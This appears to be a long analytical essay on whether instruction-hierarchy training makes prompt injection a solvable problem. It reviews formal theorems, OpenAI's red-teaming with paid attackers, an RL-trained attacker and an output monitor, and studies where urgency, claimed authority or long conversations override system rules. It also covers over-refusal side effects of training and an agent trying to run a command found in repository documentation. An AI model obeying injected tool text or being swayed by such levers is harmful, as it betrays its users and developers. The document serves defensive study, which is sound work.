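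A preference would be nearly as good as a boundary if the developer knew the maximum pull any text could have and set r far enough above it. Nobody knows that maximum, but if it were 8, the formula shows that raising r to 22 would keep the chance below one in a million for every possible text.

Real models are more complicated than this. Training on an attack probably makes a model less responsive to similar attacks, as well as making it favor the higher-priority role more in general, and a model may protect some instructions better than others.

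### The argument in three premises

The case that role-weighting cannot be a boundary rests on three premises, of which the last is the most open to dispute.

**One network processes all the text.** The system message and Bob's email pass through the same layers, and a word starts as the same list of numbers in either place. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compared a collection of system prompts with a collection of user messages and found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts, depending on the tokenizer, also appeared in the user messages. Other designs are possible, such as separate networks for trusted and untrusted text that exchange information only through a narrow interface, but ordinary chat models don't use them.

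Text in lower roles must influence the output. The assistant can't report that Bob wants to meet at ten unless his email affects what it writes. Ideally, the email would influence the summary but not which function the assistant calls. But a single network produces both through the same sequence of token predictions, and only training keeps the two kinds of influence apart.

These two premises show that a learned preference is not a boundary as defined above, because the untrusted text influences the mechanism that decides. But a developer might not care about the definition if that influence was never strong enough to do harm, so the argument is still incomplete.

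There is no known proof that an attacker must do some minimum amount of work to find a text that controls a given model.

Some formal guarantees exist for related problems. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) strengthens the certificate against jailbreaks for SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. The original certificate relies on the assumption that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed, while the newer one requires only that it probably stops working. This weaker assumption suits the near-gibberish strings that attackers' programs optimise character by character. An order in plain English usually still works with a few typos, so the certificate would offer little protection against Bob.

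The third premise describes what is known now, and someone could later prove a bound. "Cannot be a boundary" is therefore too strong if it means that role-weighting could never offer comparable protection, but the argument does show that nobody can promise such protection now.

### What the formal limits prove

Several papers claim to prove that prompting can always defeat a model's training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component P(−) and a well-behaved one P(+):

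P = α × P(−) + (1 − α) × P(+)

The number α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt. Good training makes α tiny. After a prompt s, the weight of the bad component becomes

1 / (1 + [(1 − α) / α] × [P(+)(s) / P(−)(s)])

This is the toy formula, with r = log[(1 − α) / α] and a = log[P(−)(s) / P(+)(s)]. A prompt has a strong pull if the bad component is much more likely than the good one to produce it.

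Wolf and colleagues then assume that the two components stay distinguishable. However long the prompt already is, each further sentence drawn from the bad component raises a by more than some fixed amount β on average. The pull then has no maximum. They score behaviour from −1 to +1 and let γ be a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds. Their main theorem states that, for any α above zero, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length of

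(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. Their experiments on Meta's Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives between about one and seven sentences. Making the bad component a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences even at the lowest β.

Another theorem in the paper covers a fixed prompt that developers put before the conversation to keep the model well behaved, which is one use of a system message. Under some extra assumptions, such a prompt only makes the attacker write more text, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

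Wolf and colleagues could not extract a bad component from a real model to test the theory. As a substitute, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on statements expressing the opposite of agreeableness, and sampled prompts from it. The ordinary chat model began to produce the same kind of statement after a few sentences of these prompts. Adding the default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

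The theorem gives good reason to suspect that an attacker's influence has no upper limit, but it doesn't prove this for a model with role training. Although any distribution can be split into two parts, the theorem assumes that the parts remain distinguishable after any amount of text. It also treats the prompt as a single string with no roles. If training taught a model that badly behaved text in a tool message is not evidence of how the assistant behaves, the assumption that the parts remain distinguishable might fail for tool messages.

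Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, address prompt injection directly by defining a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. In a model with this property, decisions about refusing, using tools or writing to memory may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how it is encoded. Replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, for instance, should not change those decisions. They claim that no amount of training inside a shared network can guarantee the property.

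The proof's main step is that training covers a finite number of versions of a request, while the possible versions are practically unlimited. Correct behaviour on the training versions therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the others. But it doesn't follow that the property must fail for some version, as the proof concludes, because a model trained on finitely many versions could still behave correctly on every possible version.

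Part of their proof concerns how well a network can tell trusted text from untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same internal state and 0 if they produce the same states equally often. For single words the error is above zero, because "the" looks the same everywhere. Later internal states also take in the surrounding text and the role markers, and for these Pant and colleagues assume an overlap instead of proving it. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the internal states for system prompts and user messages differed most at layer 8 and less in later layers. The two collections also differ in subject and style, so these measurements say little about how well a model tracks roles.

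The property itself misses much of the problem. A model that forwarded the inbox however Bob phrased his order would satisfy it perfectly.

A third result, from *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), concerns wrappers, a different kind of defence that rewrites a prompt before the model receives it. The paper proves that a wrapper can't at once give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. If it does the first two, it must also leave unchanged some prompts on the edge of the safe region, which are not strictly safe. The proof is sound and software has checked it, but Bhatt and colleagues state that it does not rule out safety through training, so it is no argument against role-weighting.

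### Could a small enough probability be good enough?

A defender of role-weighting could reply that security doesn't require certainty. People call a 128-bit cryptographic key secure even though a thief has a chance of about 3 in 10^39 of guessing it on the first attempt. If training made successful injections rare enough, the difference between a preference and a boundary would hardly matter.

This is right in principle, since security doesn't require a probability of exactly zero. But the chance of guessing a random key is the same for every guess, however clever the thief. A model's attack success rate is an average over the attacks somebody happened to try, and a real attacker doesn't pick from that list at random. In the toy model with r at 6, the 0.25% figure applies only to texts with a pull of 0.

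An attacker can also learn from failed injections, whereas a wrong guess at a key shows only that the guess was wrong. If one wording of an injection works once in 400 attempts and another works once in four, the attacker knows which one to develop. Better protection may also add very little to the attacker's work. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it, but in the framework of Wolf and colleagues, with β at 5, halving α lengthens the prompt the attacker needs by about a seventh of a sentence.

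Cryptography doesn't rest on complete proofs either. Cryptographers assume that nobody can break a good cipher much faster than by guessing the key. But they state such assumptions precisely, and experts have publicly tried to refute them for decades. Role-weighting has no comparable hardness assumption, such as a claim that finding an email that controls a given model takes at least a billion attempts. If researchers proposed one and it survived years of serious attack, the comparison with cryptography would be much stronger.

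Until then, a low attack success rate is still useful, especially when an attacker gets few attempts and a successful attack does little damage.

### The NCSC's warning about SQL injection

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". In his December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it can lead developers to expect a fix like parameterised queries.

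David C puts SQL injection in the same family as buffer overflows, in which a program writes too much data into memory and the machine may then run some of it as code. A good fix for either can enforce a separation of data and instructions that the machine already has. He lists training models to prioritise instructions among the attempts to "overlay" such a separation on language models, and he thinks it's very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

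David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a confused model can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

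Role training teaches a language model to distinguish between data and instructions, so his statement that it makes no such distinction needs some qualification. But because the distinction is learned, it gives developers nothing like the guarantee of a parameterised query.

Pant and colleagues partly disagree with this position, although they don't present their paper as a reply to it. They liken prompt injection to buffer overflows, the kind of comparison David C warns against. Engineers needed about three decades to contain buffer overflows, using several layers of protection, including processors that prevent data from running as code. Pant and colleagues expect language models to follow a similar path, through new architectures that separate instructions from data. They agree with the NCSC that today's models lack this boundary, but they think engineers could replace the current design.

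ASIDE, a method that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different internal representations from the first layer onwards, has been cited as an early example of an enforced boundary. That probably overstates what ASIDE does. An unforgeable mark on every token gives the network more reliable information about where the text came from, but the network still has to learn how to use it.

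## How far does the training reduce attacks in its developers' own tests?

OpenAI has published detailed results for two rounds of role-weighting, one on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024 and one on GPT-5-Mini in March 2026. After training, both models resisted far more of the attacks that researchers had written in advance. In the second round, OpenAI also let people and another model revise their attacks against the trained model, and a fair number of those attacks still worked.

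### GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024

Wallace and colleagues compared a GPT-3.5 Turbo given role-weighting training with a version trained only on ordinary examples. The two scored about equally on standard tests of general ability.

The version with hierarchy training did better on all the main attack tests, by up to 63%, with the largest gain in protecting the system message from extraction. On attack types that the researchers left out of the training, it improved by up to 34%. Both figures are the best result in a group of tests, not an average.

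Some of the scoring was very literal. In one test, the system message contained a secret password, and an attack counted as successful only if the exact password appeared in the reply, so a model that spelled it backwards would have passed.

Two details in Wallace and colleagues' appendix cast doubt on whether the model resisted the left-out attacks because it had learned the ranking of roles. The injections in the tool test came from an attacker model like the one that wrote the training injections, so they were probably similar in style even though the setting was new. According to the appendix, the researchers also put the jailbreaks in the system message, which is the highest role. Trusting that role more should have made the model more likely to comply, so if the appendix is accurate, something other than the ranking must explain why the model refused more often. Training may have made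 it more likely to refuse when text looks like an attack.

The over-refusal results fit that explanation. The trained version handled most harmless requests nearly as well as the comparison model, but it did worse on harmless questions about the system message and on harmless requests inside text that resembles a jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues had designed these two test sets to catch the most likely side effects, and they expected no noticeable harm in ordinary use.

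All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Wallace and colleagues warned that powerful attacks would probably still work, and left open whether models could ever become robust enough for agents in high-stakes jobs. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

### GPT-5-Mini on fixed tests

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family, on IH-Challenge. They measured robustness, the share of prompts on which the model obeys the higher-ranked instruction despite a conflicting one below it. Averaged over 16 tests, robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, which means that failures fell from 15.9% to 5.9%. The individual results vary a great deal:

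| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| TensorTrust (attacks from an online game), system against user | 86% | 94% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |

The gain is smaller on tasks not used in training. Guo and colleagues list twelve role-conflict tests with tasks from other sources, and the average score on them rose from about 89% to 95%. Scores on conflicts between the system message and the developer message did not improve, and the researchers do not explain why.

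Some of the remaining failures may be judging errors. Many of the outside tests use a language model as judge, and Guo and colleagues show two cases in which a judge got it wrong. In one, the model answered in JSON, as the system message required, but the judge still counted the attack as successful.

The training also made the model better at following safety rules in the system message. With such rules in place, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7% on a set of difficult conversations, and the model stayed about as helpful as before.

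The most striking result in the paper is the perfect score on OpenAI's internal injection test, up from 44%. In this test, hostile tool output tries to make an agent do things like send malicious emails. OpenAI's researchers generated the attacks adversarially, and OpenAI compares them to one it had demonstrated on an older version of its Atlas browser. Attacks chosen because they beat older models will tend to make an older model look bad, and some may fail against any model that has changed enough. This could explain part of the improvement, and why the CyberSecEval 2 score moved by only three points.

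If a model resists all of 300 randomly chosen attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% even against attacks of exactly the same kind, at the 95% confidence level.

### Paid attackers with bounties

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 remote workers across the United States, with education ranging from high school to a PhD. The workers attacked three systems: the original GPT-5-Mini, the trained model, and the trained model with an output monitor. The monitor was the same trained model, used to check each response for violations of the hierarchy and block any it found.

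Each worker received ten assignments, each on a different type of task, such as getting the model to reveal a PIN. Workers could refine an attack after seeing how the model responded. On top of base pay, OpenAI offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of system and task type, and split it among everyone who succeeded on that combination. Hard combinations therefore paid more per winner, and workers who shared a successful attack with others would reduce their own payout.

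| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success rate per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training cut the share of broken tasks by about two-thirds, even though the workers made more attempts against the trained model. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the training works. The extra benefit of the monitor is less certain, because chance alone might produce the difference between about 31 broken tasks and 19.

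The workers found attacks that the automatic attacker had missed, even on tasks that should have favoured the model. There were 19 task types, which matches the number of single-rule types in IH-Challenge. Single-rule tasks are one of the two groups on which the model had already reached nearly the maximum reward in training.

A "task" in these results seems to mean one worker's assignment, since 265 tasks over 19 types comes to about 14 workers per type. If so, 11.7% is the chance that a single worker succeeds, whereas a popular product faces many attackers. The published totals don't show how many of the 19 rules were broken by at least one person. It could be as few as two, if nearly everyone assigned to those two succeeded, or as many as all 19.

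These results can't be compared directly with the perfect score on the internal test, because the workers attacked simple rules in a chat, not an agent with an inbox. Guo and colleagues report no adaptive test of injections in tool output for this model. But their results on IH-Challenge tasks show that a model can resist one attacker almost perfectly and be much more vulnerable to another.

### From success per attempt to success per task

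The last two columns of the table are connected by the calculation from the first section. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the trained model, p is 0.004 and n is about 52, so the formula predicts that the workers would break 1 − 0.996^52, or about 19%, of tasks. They broke only 11.7%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because any rate that rounds to 0.4% gives a prediction of at least 16%. The formula's prediction is also too high for the original model, but by less (39%, against an actual 36.2%). With the monitor, the prediction is 8% and the actual figure is 7.1%, a difference within rounding error.

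The most likely reason for the gap is that some tasks are much easier to break than others. Extra attempts add little on easy tasks, where the attacker has probably succeeded already, or on nearly impossible ones. With the same average success rate per attempt, an attacker therefore breaks fewer tasks than if all tasks were equally hard.

The mixtures below use invented numbers, but all three have an average success rate of about 0.4% per attempt.

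| Mixture of tasks | Broken after 52 attempts | Broken after 500 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task gives way at 0.4% per attempt | 19% | 87% |
| 16% of tasks give way at 2.5%, the rest never | 12% | 16% |
| 8% of tasks give way at 3.9%, the rest at 0.1% | 12% | 44% |

The second and third mixtures both fit the workers' results, but they imply very different outcomes for an attacker who keeps trying. Around 50 attempts per task are too few to distinguish a rule that nobody will ever break from one that somebody will soon break. The average also hides the higher risk to some developers. In the second mixture, a developer whose rule is among the weak 16% has a 73% chance of seeing it broken within 52 attempts.

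Differences in the number of attempts per task may also contribute to the gap, because they don't average out in the formula and so lower the true figure. Some workers may also have repeated an attack after it worked. If the published 0.4% pools all attempts, it implies about 55 successes on only 31 broken tasks. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 0.4%.

### Attackers that learn

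In a further test, Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and instead trained the attacker, a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker whenever it got the model to break a higher-ranked instruction. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually on all three groups of attack tasks. The output monitor slowed this progress but did not prevent it.

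Few real attackers can train a frontier model against their target for thousands of rounds, and a developer could retrain the target in the meantime. The experiment still shows that the low starting success rate reflected what the attacker knew at the time, and that attacks can succeed more often as the attacker learns.

OpenAI next retrained the target, using GPT-Red, an attacker that it had trained together with a group of defenders. In a controlled comparison on IH-Challenge tasks, OpenAI found that defenders became more robust, and did so faster, when the attacker was also learning than when it was frozen. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a later model.

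GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts to attack GPT-5.6 in scenarios held out from training, even though it could test its attacks first. This test is much harder than a fixed list of attacks, and every earlier model in the comparison did worse. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by GPT-Red, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it resists attackers who think differently. At a rate of 4% per attempt, an attacker would also have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 independent attempts.

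OpenAI kept other attacks out of the training as well, including the stronger half of a collection by GPT-Red and every attack on coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these sets, and 89% in the best one. Errors in the labels account for some of the shortfall, but OpenAI concludes that robustness "remains far from solved".

### Worse answers and needless refusals

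The IH-Challenge training made GPT-5-Mini slightly worse to talk to. Guo and colleagues found that its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66 on questions representative of ChatGPT use. A separate score for how well its style suits users fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on hard science and mathematics questions barely changed.

The paper calls these "slight regressions", while OpenAI's announcement lists the same numbers under the heading "No capability regressions". The paper's description is fairer. A five-point loss in win rate is modest, but a company might well hesitate to accept it in a chat product.

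The model's score for handling harmless requests without over-refusing rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on IH-Challenge's own test, which closely resembles the training tasks. On a similar test built from TensorTrust, it barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. The training seems to have avoided adding over-refusal without reducing it in general.

This depended on the tasks that penalise needless refusals. Without them, the score for harmless requests fell to 0.83, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61. But average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, and the safety score also rose, so a developer who looked only at attack success would have chosen the version without these tasks.

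The simplest tasks, which have a single rule, caused part of the over-refusal. A model trained only on the two harder groups, with no penalty for needless refusals, scored 0.90 on harmless requests. Adding the single-rule tasks lowered the score to 0.83. Many of these tasks involve a secret PIN or password, and a model can easily earn the reward by refusing whenever one comes up.

Guo and colleagues also tried five additional defences on the fixed tests, including repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text and having a second model rewrite the response. Some of these made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little loss of ability. When added to the trained model, they brought small gains in robustness with larger losses in ability, and some reduced both.

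### Ignoring text that the task needs

A model can also resist an injection by leaving out text it should have used. Suppose a user asks for a translation of an email that contains the sentence "Please send me the report." A good translation includes that sentence, but a model that has learned to ignore instructions in untrusted text may drop it, and would still pass an ordinary injection test.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 1,168 examples of translating, editing, extracting names and counting. Each text contains a planted question, and the output shows whether the model answered the question, treated it as part of the text, or ignored it. In one example, the task is to list all the universities in a passage, and the planted question mentions another university. A model that treats the question as part of the text includes that university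 in its list.

Security is the share of cases in which the model did not answer the planted question, and fidelity is the share in which the model did not ignore that question. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B without any defence had 96.5% fidelity but 47.8% security. With SecAlign, which trains the model on pairs of good and bad responses, security rose to 99.3% and fidelity fell to 71.0%.

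Two defences for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B show why security alone is a poor measure of a defence. DefensiveTokens adds a few optimised tokens to the input without changing the model's weights.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Answered the planted question | Ignored it | Processed it as text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

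(The rows don't add up to 100%, partly because a model can both translate a question and answer it.) Both defences nearly eliminated the hijacks. SecAlign got the model to do its task correctly in many of the previously hijacked cases, while DefensiveTokens mostly made it skip the text.

The 2024 training by Wallace and colleagues taught the model two ways to handle an injected instruction. The verb-listing examples taught it to process the instruction like any other text, while the web-browsing examples taught it to leave the instruction out. Neither their over-refusal tests nor those for IH-Challenge would reliably detect that a sentence had been left out.

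How much fidelity matters depends on the job. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep or drop a suspicious passage. Let α be the probability that the passage is dangerous, C(sec) the cost of a hijack and C(fid) the cost of losing harmless text. Dropping the passage is the better choice when

α > C(fid) / (C(fid) + C(sec))

One trained level of caution can't suit both an agent with access to a bank account and a translator with no tools. For the agent, a hijack might be 99 times as bad as a lost sentence, in which case it should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. For the translator, a lost sentence might be 99 times as bad as a hijack, and the threshold would then be 99%.

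Further training can reduce this trade-off, though. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of the 8B model further, ranking processing the planted text as the best response, ignoring it as second best and obeying it as the worst. On editing tasks, which this training did not include, the model then ignored the planted text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and obeyed it no more often than before.

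The evidence is also weaker for agents. In 252 scenarios with tools, SecAlign reduced the 8B model's fidelity only from 40.9% to 37.3%, so most of the text lost with SecAlign was also lost without it. The tests used only fixed planted texts, and nobody has measured how fidelity changes when an attacker adapts.

### Checks from outside OpenAI

No outside group appears to have repeated either of OpenAI's experiments. Repeating the 2024 work would be difficult because, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out, the training data is closed. OpenAI released the IH-Challenge tasks and graders, so others can train their own models on them, but the trained GPT-5-Mini is an internal model.

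The closest thing to an independent check is *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA and Berkeley whose first author also led the work on StruQ. Chen and colleagues divide a task into goals, which state what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. They found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or in NVIDIA's own training set, HieraSuite. Bob's email is close to a conflict between two goals, because the user wants a message read out and Bob wants an inbox forwarded.

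To fill the gap, the developers had one language model propose simple text operations and another check them, then paired the 99 they kept. In one example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response wraps the user's message in tags without following it. A program can produce both the right and the wrong response, so the 9,544 examples don't need a judge.

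These examples teach the model to treat lower-ranked text as material to work on, which IH-Challenge's conflicts mostly don't do. The model must also keep the text, so these examples should reduce fidelity less than training that rewards ignoring the text, though Chen and colleagues did not measure this.

The developers fine-tuned two open models with direct preference optimisation and tested them on four outside benchmarks. They divided each model's performance when instructions conflict by its performance on the same task without a conflict, so that a model's general inability to do a task wouldn't be mistaken for disobedience. This ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. In one test case, a user asked for an analysis of a software repository whose documentation contained an installation command. Before training, Qwen tried to run the command.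 After training, it summarised the repository and asked whether to run the command.

Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little, rising 1.7 points for Qwen and falling 1.1 for Gemma. In a few cases the models did better with a conflict than without one, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of excessive caution.

This supports OpenAI's broader claim that practice on artificial conflicts carries over to realistic ones, including injections in tool output. It does not confirm the numbers for GPT-5-Mini, because the models, training method and data were different, and Chen and colleagues tested no adaptive attacks. They also combined their examples with part of HieraSuite, not with IH-Challenge, so it is unknown whether the missing type of conflict explains any of the attacks that still worked on OpenAI's model.

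## What kinds of text outweigh a system message?

Role-weighting competes with other behaviors a model has learned, such as doing what the user has just asked and treating urgent requests as important. Other text can therefore outweigh a system message even when nobody is attacking the model. Researchers have studied this using pairs of contradictory but harmless instructions.

### When the user is allowed to win

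A user's instruction should sometimes override a default. Guidelines are the lowest rank in OpenAI's Model Spec, so if a guideline suggests short answers and the user asks for a long one, the model should write a long one. A developer's rule in the system message ranks above the user's instructions, so a model that drops the rule at the user's request has failed, unless the developer allowed the change.

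Developers often don't say whether an instruction in the system message is a strict rule or a default that users can change. "Answer in English", for example, could apply always or only until a user asks for another language. Most benchmarks treat it as a strict rule and count an answer in French as a failure even when the user asked for French, so some of the failures they report would not bother the developer. Developers can remove the doubt by stating which settings users may change.

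### Contradictory formatting rules

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models follow the system message when it contradicts the user on something simple. They took 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of rules that no response can satisfy together:

- English or French
- all capitals or all lowercase
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
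- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
- including two keywords or avoiding them
- using the word "like" at least five times or less than twice

The researchers put one rule in the system message and the other in the user message with the task. They also ran each case with the rules swapped, for a total of 1,200 cases, and used programs to check which rule each response obeyed.

The table shows how often six models from 2024 followed a rule given on its own, and how often they followed only the system message's rule when two rules conflicted. In the third column of figures, the system message also included an instruction to always follow its rule. In the last column, the prompt included labels for both rules, and the user message specified which had priority.

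| Model | Rule alone | Conflict | Conflict, with emphasis | Conflict, with labels and stated priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

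All six models could follow the rules, and most could apply a priority when the prompt spelled it out, but they did not reliably associate the system role with priority. When the rules were labelled, all six even obeyed the stated priority 1 to 15 percentage points more often when it was given in the user message than in the system message.

Some responses satisfied neither rule, so Geng and colleagues exclude them by using the ratio R1 / (R1 + R2), where R1 is the share of responses that follow only the system message's rule and R2 the share that follow only the user's. They tested every pair of rules both ways round, so a model unaffected by roles or order would score 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 47.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.6% and Qwen 14.4%, which means that Claude and Qwen strongly favoured the user's message.

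OpenAI's two models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to instruction hierarchy training. Consistent with this, GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 12% of its responses and followed the user's rule in only 0.7% of those, although it satisfied neither rule in about half of them. If they are right, the training had mostly removed a preference for the user's message but had not yet created one for the system message.

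Geng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four of the six kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two. The gains were inconsistent, even though the tasks were the same in training and testing.

### Urgency and specificity

Urgent wording makes a model more likely to favour a request. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) put two contradictory requests in one user message, such as arguing that remote work improves productivity and arguing that it reduces productivity. They added a phrase, eight words long on average, before the second request to change how it sounded but not what it asked for. They tested 50 pairs of requests and 400 phrases of 13 kinds on five open-weight models from the Kimi, Qwen and Mistral families.

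Without a phrase, the models usually tried to satisfy both requests. Since any extra text might draw attention to the second request, the researchers also tested nonsense of similar length. The table shows how often the models followed only the second request, averaged across the five models.

| Text before the second request | Followed only the second request |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.8% |
| Nonsense | 26.3% |
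| A hypothetical setting | 25.2% |
| A claim that others agree or comply | 26.1% |
| Endorsement by an authority | 44.9% |
| Urgency or distress | 51.9% |
| An order to put this request first | 56.9% |
| A claim to hold power over the model | 62.1% |
| An appeal to return a favour | 63.2% |

Urgent phrases had about twice the effect of nonsense phrases. They had a larger effect in every model, although the rate ranged from 24% for Mistral 7B to 70% for the largest Qwen model. The kinds of phrase ranked similarly across the models, so the pattern is probably not specific to one company's training.

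These prompts had no system message, so the two requests had equal rank, and urgency determined which one the model followed. The study can't show how often the model would follow an urgent request instead of a system rule.

The evidence on specificity is weaker. The framing study kept the requests fixed, partly so that differences in specificity could not affect the result. *Control Illusion* includes a version with longer, more detailed wording, but that version expands both rules. With the longer wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the system message's rule more often (41.0%, up from 20.3%) and GPT-4o followed it less often (35.8%, down from 47.0%). A proper test would make one instruction more specific and leave the other unchanged.

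There is still good reason to expect specific requests to have an advantage, because the model doesn't have to work out whether they apply, as it does with a general rule.

### Claimed authority, expertise and consensus

The conference version of *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment on social status. The researchers put both formatting rules in the user message and attributed them to sources of different status: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a large majority of experts and a minority. They varied the order of the rules and which rule had the higher-status source. The figures are the same ratio as before, so they leave out responses that satisfied neither rule.

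| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies influence models more than the distinction between system and user messages does. They suggest that models learn these hierarchies from the huge body of text used in early training, whereas role labels come later and are less familiar.

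Every social figure is higher than the system figure for the same model, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the system message always comes before the user's, while the social experiment balances the order. There, 50% means that status had no effect, so Qwen's 54.0% is a very small effect, and Claude's 32.4% would mean that it sided with the intern more often than with the CEO. But an expert majority clearly influenced all three models, and all three kinds of status influenced GPT-4o mini.

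*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports similar tests on Llama and Qwen models. The models followed the higher-status rule in 31% to 61% of responses and the system message's rule in only 4% to 18%. These are shares of all responses, so 50% is not a neutral point, but the same gap appears in two Llama models that the earlier social experiment did not include.

The effect of claiming a consensus depends heavily on the wording. Consensus was the strongest of the three social cues in *Control Illusion*, which cited a majority of experts. It did no better than nonsense in the framing study, which used vaguer phrases, such as a remark that most other AI assistants had managed the task. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by trying different versions of a claim. In the framing study, the ten most effective phrases won 74% to 85% of the time, and the ten least effective won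 less than 11% of the time.

None of these experiments tests whether a claim of status in the user's message can outweigh a rule in the system message. They show that both status and roles influence models, but not what happens when a user who claims to be the CEO asks the model to break a developer's rule.

### Position and repetition

In *Control Illusion*, the user's message always comes after the system message, which could explain part of the user message's advantage. The experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of role.

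When two instructions have the same rank, being last seems to matter little. In the framing study's plain condition, models followed only the first request in 9.0% of cases and only the second in 3.8%. But position did matter for the added phrases. In a preliminary trial, the variance in compliance with the request that had the phrase was about nine times as large when that request came second, so the researchers always put the phrase in the second request.

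The user's position next to the task can't fully explain why models followed the user's rule. When Geng and colleagues repeated the task in the system message, five of the six models followed the system message's rule less often. GPT-4o's rate fell from 47.0% to 31.3%.

Guo and colleagues repeated the higher-ranked instruction as an extra defence, placing the repeat after the untrusted text. This also changed the instruction's position, so even a clear gain would not show that repetition was the cause. None of these studies measured whether a user or a document gains influence by making the same request several times.

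### Long conversations

A system message can also lose its influence as a conversation gets longer. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, a system message with about ten lines of general advice, including an instruction to respond only in English. After some harmless conversation, the user asked for the previous answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange came before the request, and 0% of the time when eight did.

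When asked directly whether the latest message conflicted with an earlier instruction, the model detected the conflict almost every time. The rule was still in the input and the model could apply it, but only if something prompted it to check.

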